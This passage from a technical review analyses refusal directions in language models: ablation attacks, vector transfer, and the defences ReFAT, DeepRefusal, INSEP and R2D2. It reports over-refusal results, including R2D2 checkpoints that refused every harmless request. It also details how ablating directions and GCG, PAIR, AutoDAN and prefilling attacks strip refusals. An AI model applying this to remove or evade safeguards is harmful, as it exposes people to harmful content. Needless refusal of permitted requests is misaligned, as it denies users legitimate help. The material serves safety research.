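A broader vector could help even though ablation removes only one direction. Suppose refusal depends on two features, one along each axis, and a harmful prompt sits at (3, 3). Ablating (1, 0) removes the first feature and leaves (0, 3), while ablating the broader vector (0.71, 0.71) removes both and leaves (0, 0). The broader vector is not better for every prompt. At (3, 1), ablating it leaves (1, −1), which is longer than the (0, 1) left by ablating (1, 0).

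A single vector can remove both features completely only if their ratio is the same for every prompt, in which case they would form a single direction in the spectrum. The LAT model's spectrum has a large second direction. If that direction is a feature of refusal, a single vector should not remove refusal completely.

The transfer results also limit what LAT could have added. Removing the LAT vector lowers refusal in the original model, which has never had latent training. Removing a feature that LAT created would have no effect there, so the additional features must already have existed in the original model, and the original vector must have missed them. LAT may have made these features easier to measure, which makes this explanation similar to the cleaner-estimate one.

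Joad and colleagues computed a vector from 11 kinds of refusal, and that breadth did help. But they got it by varying the prompts, without changing the model.

### General damage

Ablating the LAT vector may also disrupt the models in general, which would lower the refusal rate if some refusals turned into nonsense. The number of refusals among the 520 replies fell from 106 to 56 in the original model, from 125 to 71 in the embedding-trained model, and from 134 to 88 in the LAT model. If about one reply in ten had turned from a refusal into nonsense, that would explain the whole drop.

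The similar drops in the three models don't rule this out. The models share most of their weights, so a vector that damages one could damage the others about equally.

Abbas and colleagues do not report how many replies were invalid in the transfer tests, and they did not test the ablated models on harmless tasks. Arditi and colleagues found small benchmark losses, but they used vectors computed from the model under test, not from a model with further training.

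Researchers often use a random vector as a control for general damage. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), for instance, uses random unit vectors to show that increases in refusal depend on the direction. This control is too weak for ablation because ablating a random direction removes very little of the hidden state. In Llama 2 7B, where a hidden state has 4,096 entries, it removes on average only 1/4,096 of the squared length. Almost any vector computed from real hidden states would remove more.

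A stricter control builds a vector from real hidden states but shuffles the labels. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used both this control and random vectors to study harmful tool calls, in which a model tries to operate external software for a harmful purpose. In their larger models, adding random vectors changed the rate of harmful calls by at most 1.63 percentage points. In Llama 3.1 70B, however, a vector from shuffled labels raised the rate by 46.50 points, more than the 27.50 points for the vector they were testing. If they had used only random vectors, the 27.50-point increase would have looked specific to the tested direction.

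### Transfer between unrelated models

All three Llama 2 models started from the same weights, so each entry of a hidden state still means roughly the same thing in all of them. Separately trained models don't share coordinates in this way. If someone copied a model, swapped the first two entries of every hidden state, and adjusted the weights to match, the copy would give identical replies, but a refusal vector of (5, 0) would become (0, 5). Ablating (5, 0) in the copy would then have no effect on refusal.

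Abbas and colleagues did not try their vectors on unrelated models. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that a refusal vector from LLaDA 8B, which generates text by filling in masked tokens, had no effect in the unrelated Llama 3 8B. The paper concludes that the vector reflects representations specific to diffusion models. However, the vector would also fail to transfer if both models represented refusal in the same way but in different coordinates.

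To transfer a vector between such models, researchers first learn a map between their hidden states. They run both models on the same texts and fit a matrix W and a constant b so that

target hidden state ≈ W × (source hidden state) + b

A refusal vector is the difference between two means, so b cancels, and the mapped vector is W times the source vector.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, fitted such maps between the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, using general text and chats. They report that, in both directions, a mapped refusal vector had the same effect as one computed in the target model. But with only 15 replies at each steering strength, the standard error can be as large as 13 percentage points, so the test could have missed a difference the size of the LAT vector's advantage. Chen, Merullo and colleagues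 (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, also used maps of this form to transfer steering vectors between models of different sizes.

Oozeer and co-authors also studied the transfer of activation interventions in 2025. According to Bello and colleagues, they got mixed or negative results from simple maps and relied mainly on a nonlinear autoencoder, a small network trained to convert one model's hidden states into the other's. They also trained the map on the same data as the steering vectors.

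If a map is fitted on both harmful and harmless prompts and fits both well, it takes the source model's mean activation for each set close to the target's. The refusal vector is the difference between these means, so the mapped vector is close to the target's own by construction. Its success is therefore weak evidence that the models represent refusal alike.

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) transferred refusal directions between transformers and models without attention, such as Falcon-Mamba 7B, using maps that could only rotate the hidden states. Removing the rotated direction made the target model answer harmful requests, while removing a random direction had much less effect. This is good evidence that the models have similar structure, but a rotation can still turn any single direction into any other, and they fitted their maps on harmful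 and harmless prompts.

Bonás and colleagues avoided the problem by fitting their maps only on benign inputs. They then compared the mapped vector with one computed in the larger model. The figures are the percentage-point increase in harmful tool calls after adding each vector.

| Larger model | Vector mapped from a smaller model | Larger model's own vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76.01 | 0.88 |
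| Ministral 3 14B | 3.62 | 7.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.50 | 76.82 |

The mapped vector had a much stronger effect than the model's own vector in Qwen and a weaker effect in the other two models. The team chose a separate strength for each vector, which may explain part of the difference. In Llama, for example, they applied the model's own vector at twice the strength of the mapped one. Qwen made very few harmful calls without intervention, which may have left too little data to estimate its own vector well. If so, the Qwen result resembles the LAT one, because in both cases a related model supplied the better estimate.

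### The parallel in image classifiers

Adversarial training can make an image classifier a better source of attacks on other classifiers. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) altered 1,000 images so that a source classifier would assign each to a chosen wrong class, then tested them on other classifiers. They varied ε, the size of the perturbations the source was trained to withstand. The table gives the percentage of images that the other classifiers assigned to the chosen class.

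| Target classifier | ε = 0 (ordinary training) | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

VGG16 is a convolutional network, like the source, and the other two are transformers. For convolutional targets, success peaked near ε = 0.1 and then fell. When the targets had also been adversarially trained, success kept rising with the robustness of the source.

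Springer and colleagues explain the peak by differences in the features that classifiers use. An ordinary classifier relies partly on fragile features that other classifiers may not use. A slightly robust one relies more on shared features, but a very robust one ignores too many of the features that ordinary classifiers use. To test this, they altered images to imitate another image's features in the source classifier, then measured how closely the two images' features matched in the target classifier. For VGG16, the cosine similarity rose from 0.333 at ε = 0 to 0.528 at ε = 0.1, then fell back to 0.333 at ε = 5. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had already proposed that robust features are more universal.

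*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) explains the peak differently. Adversarial training makes the source model's loss change more smoothly, which helps attacks transfer, but it also makes the source's gradients less like the target's, which hinders transfer. With large perturbations, the second effect outweighs the first.

The shared-features account fits the idea that LAT yields a cleaner estimate of the refusal vector. If LAT made the model rely less on incidental differences between prompts, more of the vector would reflect what the three models have in common. But the analogy is loose in several ways.

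The transfer of refusal vectors differs from the transfer of image attacks in three ways. The image attacks are changes to the input that are optimised against the source model, while the refusal vectors involve no optimisation. An attack optimised on the target model would normally work better than one transferred from another model, but the LAT vector works better on the original model than that model's own vector. The image attacks also transfer between architectures, whereas the Llama 2 models differ only in their adapters.

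The embedding-trained model also counts against the analogy with robust image classifiers. Like them, it was trained on perturbed inputs, so the analogy suggests that it should yield a strong vector. Instead, its vector was the weakest that Abbas and colleagues tested, at least on the model it came from. The analogy still suggests a useful experiment, which is to train LAT models with several norm budgets and see whether vector strength peaks at a small one.

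### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The three explanations of the LAT vector's strength make different predictions:

| Measurement | Cleaner estimate | More features | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on different kinds of harmful request | Similar for most kinds | Largest where the original vector misses a feature | Unrelated to the kind of refusal |
| Ablating the original and LAT vectors together | Little further drop in refusal | Clear further drop | More nonsense |
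| Harmless tasks and incoherent replies | Little change | Little change | Worse results |

The easiest measurement is the cosine similarity between the original vector and the LAT vector, which needs no new training or replies. If the original vector has a cosine of 0.8 with the shared direction and the LAT vector has 0.95, their cosine with each other must be between 0.57 and 0.95. If their errors are unrelated, it would be about 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. A value near zero would rule out this version of the cleaner-estimate explanation.

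Directions with a high cosine similarity can still have very different effects. When Bonás and colleagues compared vectors computed from different languages, Ministral's were the most closely aligned among their three smaller models, with an average cosine of 0.90, but its behaviour changed the least.

Training several adapters is just as important, because the LAT vector comes from only one. Researchers could train a few with latent perturbations, a few with embedding perturbations, and a few with random perturbations or none, then ablate each model's vector in every other model using the same prompts. If vectors from the runs without an adversary also outperform the original vector, further fine-tuning would be enough to explain the effect.

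The same runs could test whether averaging several vectors removes more refusal than using a typical single vector. It should if each vector is the shared direction plus an error of its own, because averaging would cancel part of the error. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) similarly averages directions from several source models, then reconstructs the result in a model from another family.

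Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, uses such controls to study a related problem, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad advice. Separately fine-tuned versions of one Qwen model shared a direction with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for the baseline. Nadaf then removed a small set of directions from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning. Over three training seeds, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. To keep nonsense out of the count, an answer counted as misaligned only if a judge model also rated it at least 50 out of 100 for coherence.

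## Training experiments that ablate the refusal direction

Nadaf removed directions during fine-tuning to prevent a bad behaviour from developing. Removing a direction can also strengthen a behaviour if the model has to produce it anyway. ReFAT (refusal feature adversarial training) and DeepRefusal apply this to refusal by training the model to refuse while the refusal direction is removed from its hidden states. Yu and colleagues proposed ReFAT in 2024 and published it at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025. Xie and colleagues tested DeepRefusal alongside the methods already described.

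Both methods are special cases of adversarial training on hidden states. They always use the perturbation δ = −r(r·x), which ablates the unit refusal vector r from a hidden state x, instead of searching for a damaging one.

### Text attacks and the refusal direction

ReFAT depends on the idea that successful text attacks have much the same effect as ablating the refusal direction. To test this, Yu and colleagues attacked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with GCG, PAIR, the genetic algorithm AutoDAN, and a set of handwritten jailbreak templates, using 400 HarmBench requests. For the attacks that succeeded, they subtracted the mean hidden state on the original requests from the mean on the attacked versions. In all but the earliest layers, this difference pointed against the refusal vector much more strongly than expected by chance, as measured by cosine similarity. Coalson and Hong later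 found that six attacks reduced hidden states' alignment with the refusal direction by up to 83%.

These measurements show that the attacks coincide with the change. To test for a causal link, Yu and colleagues kept the attacked prompts but restored the component along r to its average on the original harmful requests. Suppose r = (0.6, 0.8), the original mean is (5, 5), and an attack moves it to (3.4, 1.2). The component along r has fallen from 7 to 3, so restoring it adds 4r = (2.4, 3.2) and gives (5.8, 4.4), leaving the rest of the attack's effect in place. Restoring the component made all four attacks largely ineffective.

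The test has a weakness because adding the refusal vector makes models refuse even harmless requests, so restoring a high value might block an attack that worked in some other way. Yu and colleagues report that general ability barely changed, with Llama 3's MMLU score falling from 65.9 to 65.5, which suggests that the models had not begun to refuse everything. However, they label these scores as results of ablation in one place and of restoration in another.

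Coalson and Hong ran a similar test with a random control. They used a Gemma 2 9B model with recovery training and FlipAttack, an attack that reverses the order of the words in a request. The attack reduced the component along the refusal direction by 96.4% and succeeded 82.0% of the time. Restoring the direction lowered the success rate to 0.0%, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80.0%. So the effect depends on the direction, although this control doesn't show that suppressing it was the attack's only effect.

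### Ablation as a worst-case perturbation

Yu and colleagues also claim that ablation approximates the worst perturbation an adversary could choose, which would make it unnecessary to search for that perturbation. They compared the refusal vector with 99 random vectors of the same length and ranked all 100 by how much each one shifted the model from refusing to complying. Refusal vectors from the last few layers ranked near the top.

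Random vectors are a weak baseline, though. In 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama 3 8B's hidden states, the best of 99 random vectors typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 with any given direction. A vector with a similarity of 0.1 to the worst direction would usually be more effective than all of them and still be far from the worst case. A comparison with perturbations from a gradient search, as in LAT, would test the claim properly.

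The published formulas for this test also seem to contain errors. The safety score divides the log-probability of a refusal by the log-probability of a harmful reply. Because log-probabilities are negative, the score rises as refusal becomes less likely. For example, the score is 0.2 if the log-probability is −2 for the refusal and −10 for the harmful reply, and 5 if those values are swapped. The formulas also add the refusal vector, although ablation would subtract it. Taken literally, they would give the vector an extreme rank if adding it made refusal more likely. These may only be notation errors, but they leave some doubt about what the test measured.

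### How ReFAT trains a model

ReFAT works as follows:

1. Every four training steps, sample 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts and compute a new refusal vector at each layer, using the last token of the request.
2. With probability p = 0.5, ablate these vectors while the model processes the harmful prompts. Each layer has its own vector, and ablation covers the last three-quarters of the layers.
3. Compute the loss on the refusals to the harmful prompts.
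4. Run the harmless prompts without ablation and compute the loss on the helpful replies.
5. Update the weights to reduce both losses.

On average, the loss is

−p × log P(refusal | harmful prompt, ablated) − (1 − p) × log P(refusal | harmful prompt) − log P(helpful reply | harmless prompt)

ReFAT recomputes the refusal vectors during training so that the ablation keeps removing the refusal signal as the weights change. This adds about half a forward pass per step. A ReFAT step takes 1.5 forward passes and 1 backward pass, compared with 11 of each for CAT or LAT.

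Yu and colleagues test models using their revised formula, which resets the component along the refusal direction r to its mean on harmless prompts. This matters in Llama 3, where that mean is not near zero. They left out the reset during training because it slowed training and helped very little.

It is not entirely clear what they do instead, because their explanation describes removing the component along r, but their pseudocode subtracts the whole refusal vector. In the earlier example, the refusal vector is (3, 4) and the harmful mean is (5, 5). Removing the component moves this mean to (0.8, −0.6), while subtracting the vector moves it to the harmless mean, (2, 1). Subtraction also preserves the differences between harmful prompts along r, so a prompt with an unusually strong refusal signal would keep some of it.

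The training data were 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones, and 150 harmless requests that sound dangerous. Plain refusal training used the same data without ablation. The table gives attack success in percent.

| Model | Attack | Original model | Plain refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GCG | 27.1 | 28.3 | 13.3 |
| | PAIR | 29.9 | 29.1 | 11.5 |
| | Ablation | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
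| Mistral 7B | GCG | 63.5 | 57.5 | 16.6 |
| | PAIR | 69.7 | 43.4 | 21.8 |
| | Ablation | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B | GCG | 61.4 | 54.7 | 11.6 |
| | PAIR | 38.4 | 29.5 | 8.8 |
| | Ablation | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |

The gains over plain refusal training probably come from ablating the refusal direction during training, since the data were the same. Without any attack, the ReFAT-trained Llama 3 model answered 7.6% of requests harmfully, and ablating the direction as an attack raised that rate by less than 3 percentage points. ReFAT also withstood this attack much better than CAT or LAT, though LAT was slightly more robust to GCG.

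Some of the GCG prompts that still succeeded made the ReFAT model reply in Italian or in very colloquial English, styles unlike those of the harmless prompts used to compute the vectors. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the vectors from more varied prompts.

### Attacks with newly computed vectors

Yu and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed the refusal vectors on the trained models before testing ablation. If they used the original models' vectors, a low success rate could mean that the refusal direction had changed. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it has no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its results.

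Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026), in *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, tested their own version of ReFAT on Llama 3.2 1B. They computed a new refusal vector from the trained model and ablated it. They then computed another vector from the ablated model, and repeated this up to 20 times. The table gives refusal rates on 500 harmful prompts.

| Directions ablated | Original model | ReFAT |
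|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| 1 | 32.0% | 96.2% |
| 4 | 12.2% | 39.2% |
| 8 | 9.0% | 20.8% |
| 20 | 3.6% | 6.0% |

Ablating a newly computed refusal vector barely affected the ReFAT model, so refusal had not simply moved to a new direction that the difference of means could find. Removing several directions still suppressed refusal, and anyone who has the weights can remove twenty with little compute.

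Ablating a better estimate of the refusal direction also removed much more refusal. Merchan and colleagues used gradients to find the direction whose removal made refusal least likely while changing replies to harmless prompts as little as possible. On a similar set of 500 prompts, ablating this direction lowered the ReFAT model's refusal rate from 100% to 60.0%, and the original model's from 98.2% to 53.0%. After ablation, the ReFAT model's refusal rate was only 7 percentage points higher than the original's, a difference of about 2.2 standard errors. Much of its apparent resistance to single-vector ablation therefore came from a poor estimate of the direction, as in the embedding-trained Llama 2.

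The ReFAT model's lead over the original model in refusal rate was larger when the gradient search could remove more directions. With eight directions, the ReFAT model refused 40.8% of requests and the original model refused 16.0%. With sixteen, the ReFAT model refused 75.8%. The search must have worked poorly in that case, since the sixteen directions could have included the eight that reduced refusal more.

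Leaving layers out of the search can also make a model's refusal look harder to remove than it is. Merchan and colleagues trained a model to make the average hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts more alike. When they followed the usual practice of ignoring vectors from the last fifth of the layers, they had to ablate 11 directions to bring its refusal rate clearly below 30%. When they searched all the layers, they needed only 3, two of which came from the last layers. They did not repeat the ReFAT test with all layers, so ReFAT could have a similar weakness.

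A separate, shorter experiment shows how much the rest of the training matters. Merchan and colleagues trained four versions of the 1B model on the same refusals and helpful replies, with ablation, distillation, both, or neither. Distillation here trains the model to match the original model's next-token probabilities at the end of the prompt. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Harmful refused | Harmful refused after ablating own vector | Harmless refused | MMLU |
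|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100.0 | 98.0 | 15.6 | 45.9 |
| Distillation only | 98.0 | 50.0 | 18.2 | 46.3 |
| Ablation only | 100.0 | 87.8 | 27.2 | 45.4 |
| Both | 97.0 | 77.6 | 1.6 | 42.2 |

Training under ablation raised the refusal rate after an attack from 50.0% to 77.6% when combined with distillation, but lowered it from 98.0% to 87.8% without distillation. The model trained with neither method also resisted its own vector almost completely, so training under ablation may not be the cause of such resistance in the other models. Each version had only one training run of eight weight updates, so these differences could vary from run to run.

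### DeepRefusal

DeepRefusal uses one refusal vector throughout. Xie and colleagues compute it from the original model before training, with the search method of Arditi and colleagues, and then remove it at random places. For each layer l, Q is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. For each token position t in that layer, M follows the same rule. The hidden state becomes

x' = x − Q(l) × M(l, t) × r(r·x)

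Ablation happens only where both values are 1. At p = 0.5, the setting Xie and colleagues chose, it affects a quarter of the hidden states on average. The same rule applies to the outputs of the attention and MLP parts, with separate random draws. The refusal direction may therefore be missing at any particular layer or token, but it is still available in most places.

The training data also include the same harmful prefixes as recovery training. The loss is

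0.2 × [−log P(refusal | harmful request and prefix)] + 0.8 × [−log P(desired reply | request)]

with random ablation in both terms. As Xie and colleagues write it, the second term covers harmless requests, though they also train on harmful requests followed directly by a refusal. DeepRefusal therefore ablates the direction even while the model learns to answer harmless requests, which ReFAT does not do.

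The table compares DeepRefusal with recovery training, which uses the same data without ablation. It gives the attack success rate, in percent, after ablating each vector.

| Model | Recovery: original vector | Recovery: own vector | DeepRefusal: original vector | DeepRefusal: own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.6 | 77.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 16.3 | 80.6 | 0.0 | 36.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 76.6 | 77.4 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

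In Llama 3 and Gemma, neither the original model's refusal vector nor the trained model's own vector removed refusal after DeepRefusal. In Llama 3, vectors constructed in three other ways also gave success rates of 1.3% or less. In Llama 2, the original vector had no effect, but the trained model's own vector still worked on more than a third of the requests, which suggests that the refusal direction had partly moved. Recovery training alone produced an even larger gap between the two vectors, so the fine-tuning data probably caused this shift, while ablation during training made the trained model's own vector less than half as effective.

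When Coalson and Hong tested DeepRefusal, they found Llama 3 more vulnerable than Llama 2, the reverse of what Xie and colleagues found. Ablating a difference-of-means vector succeeded on 16.0% of requests in Llama 3 and 1.0% in Llama 2. Ablating a vector optimised with the method of Wollschläger and colleagues succeeded on 37.5% and 2.5%. The two teams used different prompts and may have used different trained copies of the models, so the 36.9% that Xie and colleagues reported for Llama 2 might not hold up in another training run.

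### Fixed, per-layer and recomputed vectors

Xie and colleagues compared several designs on Llama 3. Attack success is again in percent.

| Design | Original vector | Own vector | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 76.6 | 77.7 | 3.0 |
| One fixed vector | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| One fixed vector, no harmful prefixes | 0.2 | 0.0 | 83.7 |
| A separate vector for each layer | 74.5 | 77.4 | 0.4 |
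| Vectors recomputed during training | 69.3 | 75.8 | 76.2 |

Ablating a fixed vector during training gave almost complete protection against ablation, with or without the harmful prefixes. Ablating per-layer or recomputed vectors gave almost no more protection against ablation than training without it. The prefixes protected against prefilling.

This is surprising, because ReFAT uses a separate vector for each layer and recomputes them. Xie and colleagues found that recomputed vectors were unstable and often failed their tests for a refusal direction, which would mean that training often removed the wrong thing. A mismatch between training and testing could also matter. Xie and colleagues trained the per-layer design against one kind of ablation and tested it by removing a single vector everywhere, while Yu and colleagues used per-layer vectors for both. However, the ReFAT model of Merchan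 and colleagues trained on per-layer vectors and still resisted removal of a single vector, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

The results for the recomputed design are weak evidence against ReFAT. The design is a variant of DeepRefusal that imitates ReFAT but uses different training data and a different pattern of ablation. Its 76.2% attack success rate under prefilling also looks odd, because training with harmful prefixes alone brought this rate down to 3.0%. Either the unstable vectors undid the benefit of the prefixes, or this version was trained without them.

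### Ablation probability and over-refusal

Xie and colleagues also varied p in Llama 3. The second column is p², the average share of hidden states with the direction removed. The over-refusal rate comes from 200 harmless prompts that can look harmful.

| p | Hidden states ablated | Success, original vector | Success, own vector | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
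| 0.1 | 1% | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At p = 0.3, the original vector had lost most of its effect, but the model's own vector worked almost as well as before, so the refusal direction had moved. At p = 0.5, the model's own vector stopped working too.

The own-vector attack success rate for p = 0.5 is 3.3% here but 0.2% in the main results, although the setting should be the same. With 500 prompts, that is about 16 successful attacks versus 1, a gap too large to come from the choice of prompts. The two figures may come from different training runs or different choices of vector. Both are very low, but the effect of p could be less regular than it appears in the table.

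Raising p from 0.5 to 1 removed the last few successful attacks but increased over-refusal by 21 points, to about half of the harmless prompts. The rise in over-refusal from 20.0% to 28.5% at the chosen setting is less certain, because it is about 2 standard errors.

Compared with recovery training on the same data, DeepRefusal lowered over-refusal from 43.0% to 21.5% in Llama 2 and from 36.0% to 8.5% in Mistral. In Gemma it went from 28.5% to 30.5%, which is within the noise. Coalson and Hong also found that Llama 2 and Llama 3 answered more harmless prompts after DeepRefusal than after recovery training. However, models trained with DeepRefusal answered fewer harmless prompts than the original models did. On Coalson and Hong's 50 harmless prompts, the share answered fell from 98% to 70% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 34% in Gemma 2 2B.

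The results for ReFAT differ even more. Yu and colleagues found that Llama 3 answered 97.6% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, about the same as before training. Merchan and colleagues found that the share of harmless prompts the 1B model refused rose from 7.8% to 23.8%. Yu and colleagues trained on 150 prompts from the same collection as their test prompts, which could explain part of the difference.

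### What the models may learn

A model that keeps refusing while its refusal direction is ablated may have learned a backup mechanism for refusal, begun to represent refusal along a new direction, or become more likely to refuse in general.

Yu and colleagues' sample replies are consistent with the ReFAT model having a second way to refuse that doesn't depend on the ablated direction. With the direction ablated, the original Llama 3 opened in a friendly tone and then gave the harmful content. The ReFAT model opened in the same tone ("The old 'don't do this' alert!") and then refused. Ablation still changed the first words of the reply, but it no longer made the model comply. We can't tell from a few sample replies how common this is.

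Coalson and Hong tested redundancy more directly with their own method. In each of ten rounds, they found a refusal direction, ablated it along with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse without them. In a comparison version, they ablated only the latest direction. Both versions of Llama 3 learned several directions that caused refusals when added to hidden states. When Coalson and Hong ablated all ten directions, attack success was 1% in the model trained with all earlier directions ablated and 97% in the comparison model.

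So a model can learn several refusal directions without any of them backing up the others. During training, the comparison model could always return to a direction from an earlier round. ReFAT and DeepRefusal also remove only one direction at a time, so they don't specifically train a model to have more than one backup. The better version was not fully redundant either, since a single optimised vector gave 17.0% attack success in the same Llama 3 model, far more than the ten training directions did together.

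The evidence that refusal moved to a new direction comes mainly from Llama 3 at p = 0.3 and Llama 2 at p = 0.5, where the vector computed from the trained model worked much better than the original one. For ReFAT, a newly computed vector had little effect, which is evidence against the direction having simply moved. However, the gradient search succeeded, which shows that one direction could still control many refusals.

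A broader tendency to refuse probably explains part of the resistance at high values of p and in the 1B ReFAT model. After Merchan and colleagues ablated the optimised direction, the ReFAT model still refused 18.2% of harmless prompts, compared with 5.4% for the original model. But over-refusal can't explain all of the resistance, because the version trained with both ablation and distillation refused 77.6% of harmful prompts after ablation and only 0.6% of harmless ones.

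*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that both ReFAT and DeepRefusal teach a model to refuse without one estimated direction but leave harmful and harmless prompts easy to tell apart in its hidden states, so someone could compute another usable direction from different prompts, layers or token positions. Merchan and colleagues' results partly support this. A linear classifier could still separate the two kinds of prompt with 99.3% accuracy in the ReFAT model. But the first new difference-of-means vector barely reduced refusal, which suggests that a direction that distinguishes harmful prompts is not necessarily one the model needs in order to refuse.

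INSEP instead trains the model to make harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the refusal direction, using the measure

(difference between the two means)² ÷ (sum of the two variances)

where the means and variances are those of the components along r. Dividing by the variances stops the model from lowering the measure just by shrinking its hidden states. Other terms in the loss preserve the original model's refusals and helpful replies. The model then has to base its refusals on something other than the difference of means that ablation removes.

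## Checkpoint experiments on how refusal changes during training

Most of the studies so far compare a model before and after training, which can show that refusal changed but not when it changed or what else happened at the same time. *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a model at several checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Labunets also used checkpoints to study how the wording of the training refusals affects the refusal signal.

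### R2D2 as a comparison case

Lan and colleagues studied R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), a method from the 2024 benchmark paper *HarmBench*. R2D2 trains on text attacks that change the tokens in a prompt rather than embeddings or hidden states, so it serves here only as a comparison for embedding and latent adversarial training.

GCG needs about 20 minutes to build one attack on a 7-billion-parameter model. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and improves them as training goes on:

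1. Pick 8 prompts from the pool and run five steps of GCG on each, against the current model.
2. Update the weights to make a fixed refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely. The same update trains the model on ordinary conversations.
3. Every 50 training steps, reset a fifth of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

Lan and colleagues trained an adapter this way for 500 steps on the base version of Mistral 7B. This model had to learn to refuse during the run, whereas the Llama 2 experiments started from a chat model that already refused harmful requests. For comparison, they trained a second adapter on the same ordinary conversations without the attack prompts. The second run had no dedicated set of harmful requests paired with refusals, so a difference between the two models could come from the refusal training rather than the adversary. They ran each kind of training only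 once.

### How the team chose a direction

At each checkpoint, the team computed difference-of-means vectors at several layers and at the last five token positions. They then discarded any vector whose removal changed the model's output on safe prompts too much. To measure the change, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

sum over tokens of P(token) × log [P(token) ÷ P'(token)]

where P is the model's prediction without ablation and P' is its prediction with ablation. The average over safe prompts could be at most 0.10. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. If ablation changes these to 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.04 and the vector passes. If it changes them to 70% and 30%, the divergence is 0.12 and the vector fails.

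From the vectors that passed, they chose the one with the highest score:

score = (similarity of safe prompts to harmful ones after adding the vector) + (similarity of harmful prompts to safe ones after removing it) − KL divergence

The similarities are cosines between hidden states, so the score can't exceed 2. It doesn't count refusals. Lan and colleagues call the chosen vector a "refusal-control carrier".

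If a model refuses everything, the rule would throw out the direction it was meant to find. Removing a direction that controls refusal would turn the model's refusals of safe prompts into answers, which would greatly change its output. This problem affects the early R2D2 checkpoints, which refused every safe prompt in the tests.

The search also left out the last fifth of the layers. Mistral 7B has 32 layers, so layer 24 is close to the last layer searched, and a later layer might have given a better vector. Merchan and colleagues found that this exclusion can reverse which of two models seems harder to attack. Suppressing refusal took more directions in their trained model than in the original when they left out the last layers, but far fewer when they searched all of them.

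### The trajectory

The table shows how both models changed during training. Lan and colleagues built one set of GCG attacks and used it at every checkpoint. The safe prompts come from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The first row shows each model when it first refused reliably, at step 30 for R2D2 and step 5 for ordinary fine-tuning.

| Step | R2D2: layer of chosen vector | R2D2: attack success | R2D2: safe prompts refused | Ordinary: attack success | Ordinary: safe prompts refused |
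|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 64.0% | 28.4% |
| 50 | 23 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.5% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 24 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 57.0% | 8.0% |
| 250 | 0 | 3.5% | 66.4% | 58.8% | 7.6% |
| 500 | 0 | 25.0% | 22.8% | 57.8% | 7.6% |

At first, the R2D2 model withstood every attack because it refused everything. In a separate test of 60 ordinary requests, including everyday questions and coding tasks, it refused all of them at steps 30 and 50. By step 500, it refused 13% of them and gave a fully helpful answer to 25%. Attacks began to succeed again over the same period.

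The later checkpoints were more vulnerable than the results from the fixed attacks suggest. When the team built new GCG attacks against each checkpoint, the success rate was 0% at step 50, 41.5% at step 250 and 61.3% at step 500. With AutoDAN, the rates at the same steps were 0%, 15.8% and 27.0%. The team did not build new attacks against the ordinary model, so the fixed attacks' 57.8% success rate may also understate its vulnerability, and the two models' robustness to new attacks can't be compared.

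The final R2D2 model was also much less resistant to attack than the original in *HarmBench*, where GCG succeeded on only 5.9% of requests against a Mistral 7B model trained with R2D2 for the same number of steps. Lan and colleagues used the same pool settings but trained only small adapters on the attention weights, which may explain part of the gap. Their results may therefore not hold for the original R2D2.

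### What moved to layer 0

The chosen vector moved from layer 24 to layer 0 sometime between steps 100 and 250. At layer 0, the model has done very little processing and hidden states mostly reflect individual tokens, so a vector from that layer is unlikely to represent a decision about a whole request.

The scores suggest that the search had worse vectors to choose from at the late checkpoints. The best score was between 1.84 and 1.94 up to step 100, then fell to 1.13 and 1.07. Most of the drop came from the first term of the score, which fell from about 0.97 to about 0.20. Adding the chosen vector there no longer made safe prompts look much like harmful ones inside the model.

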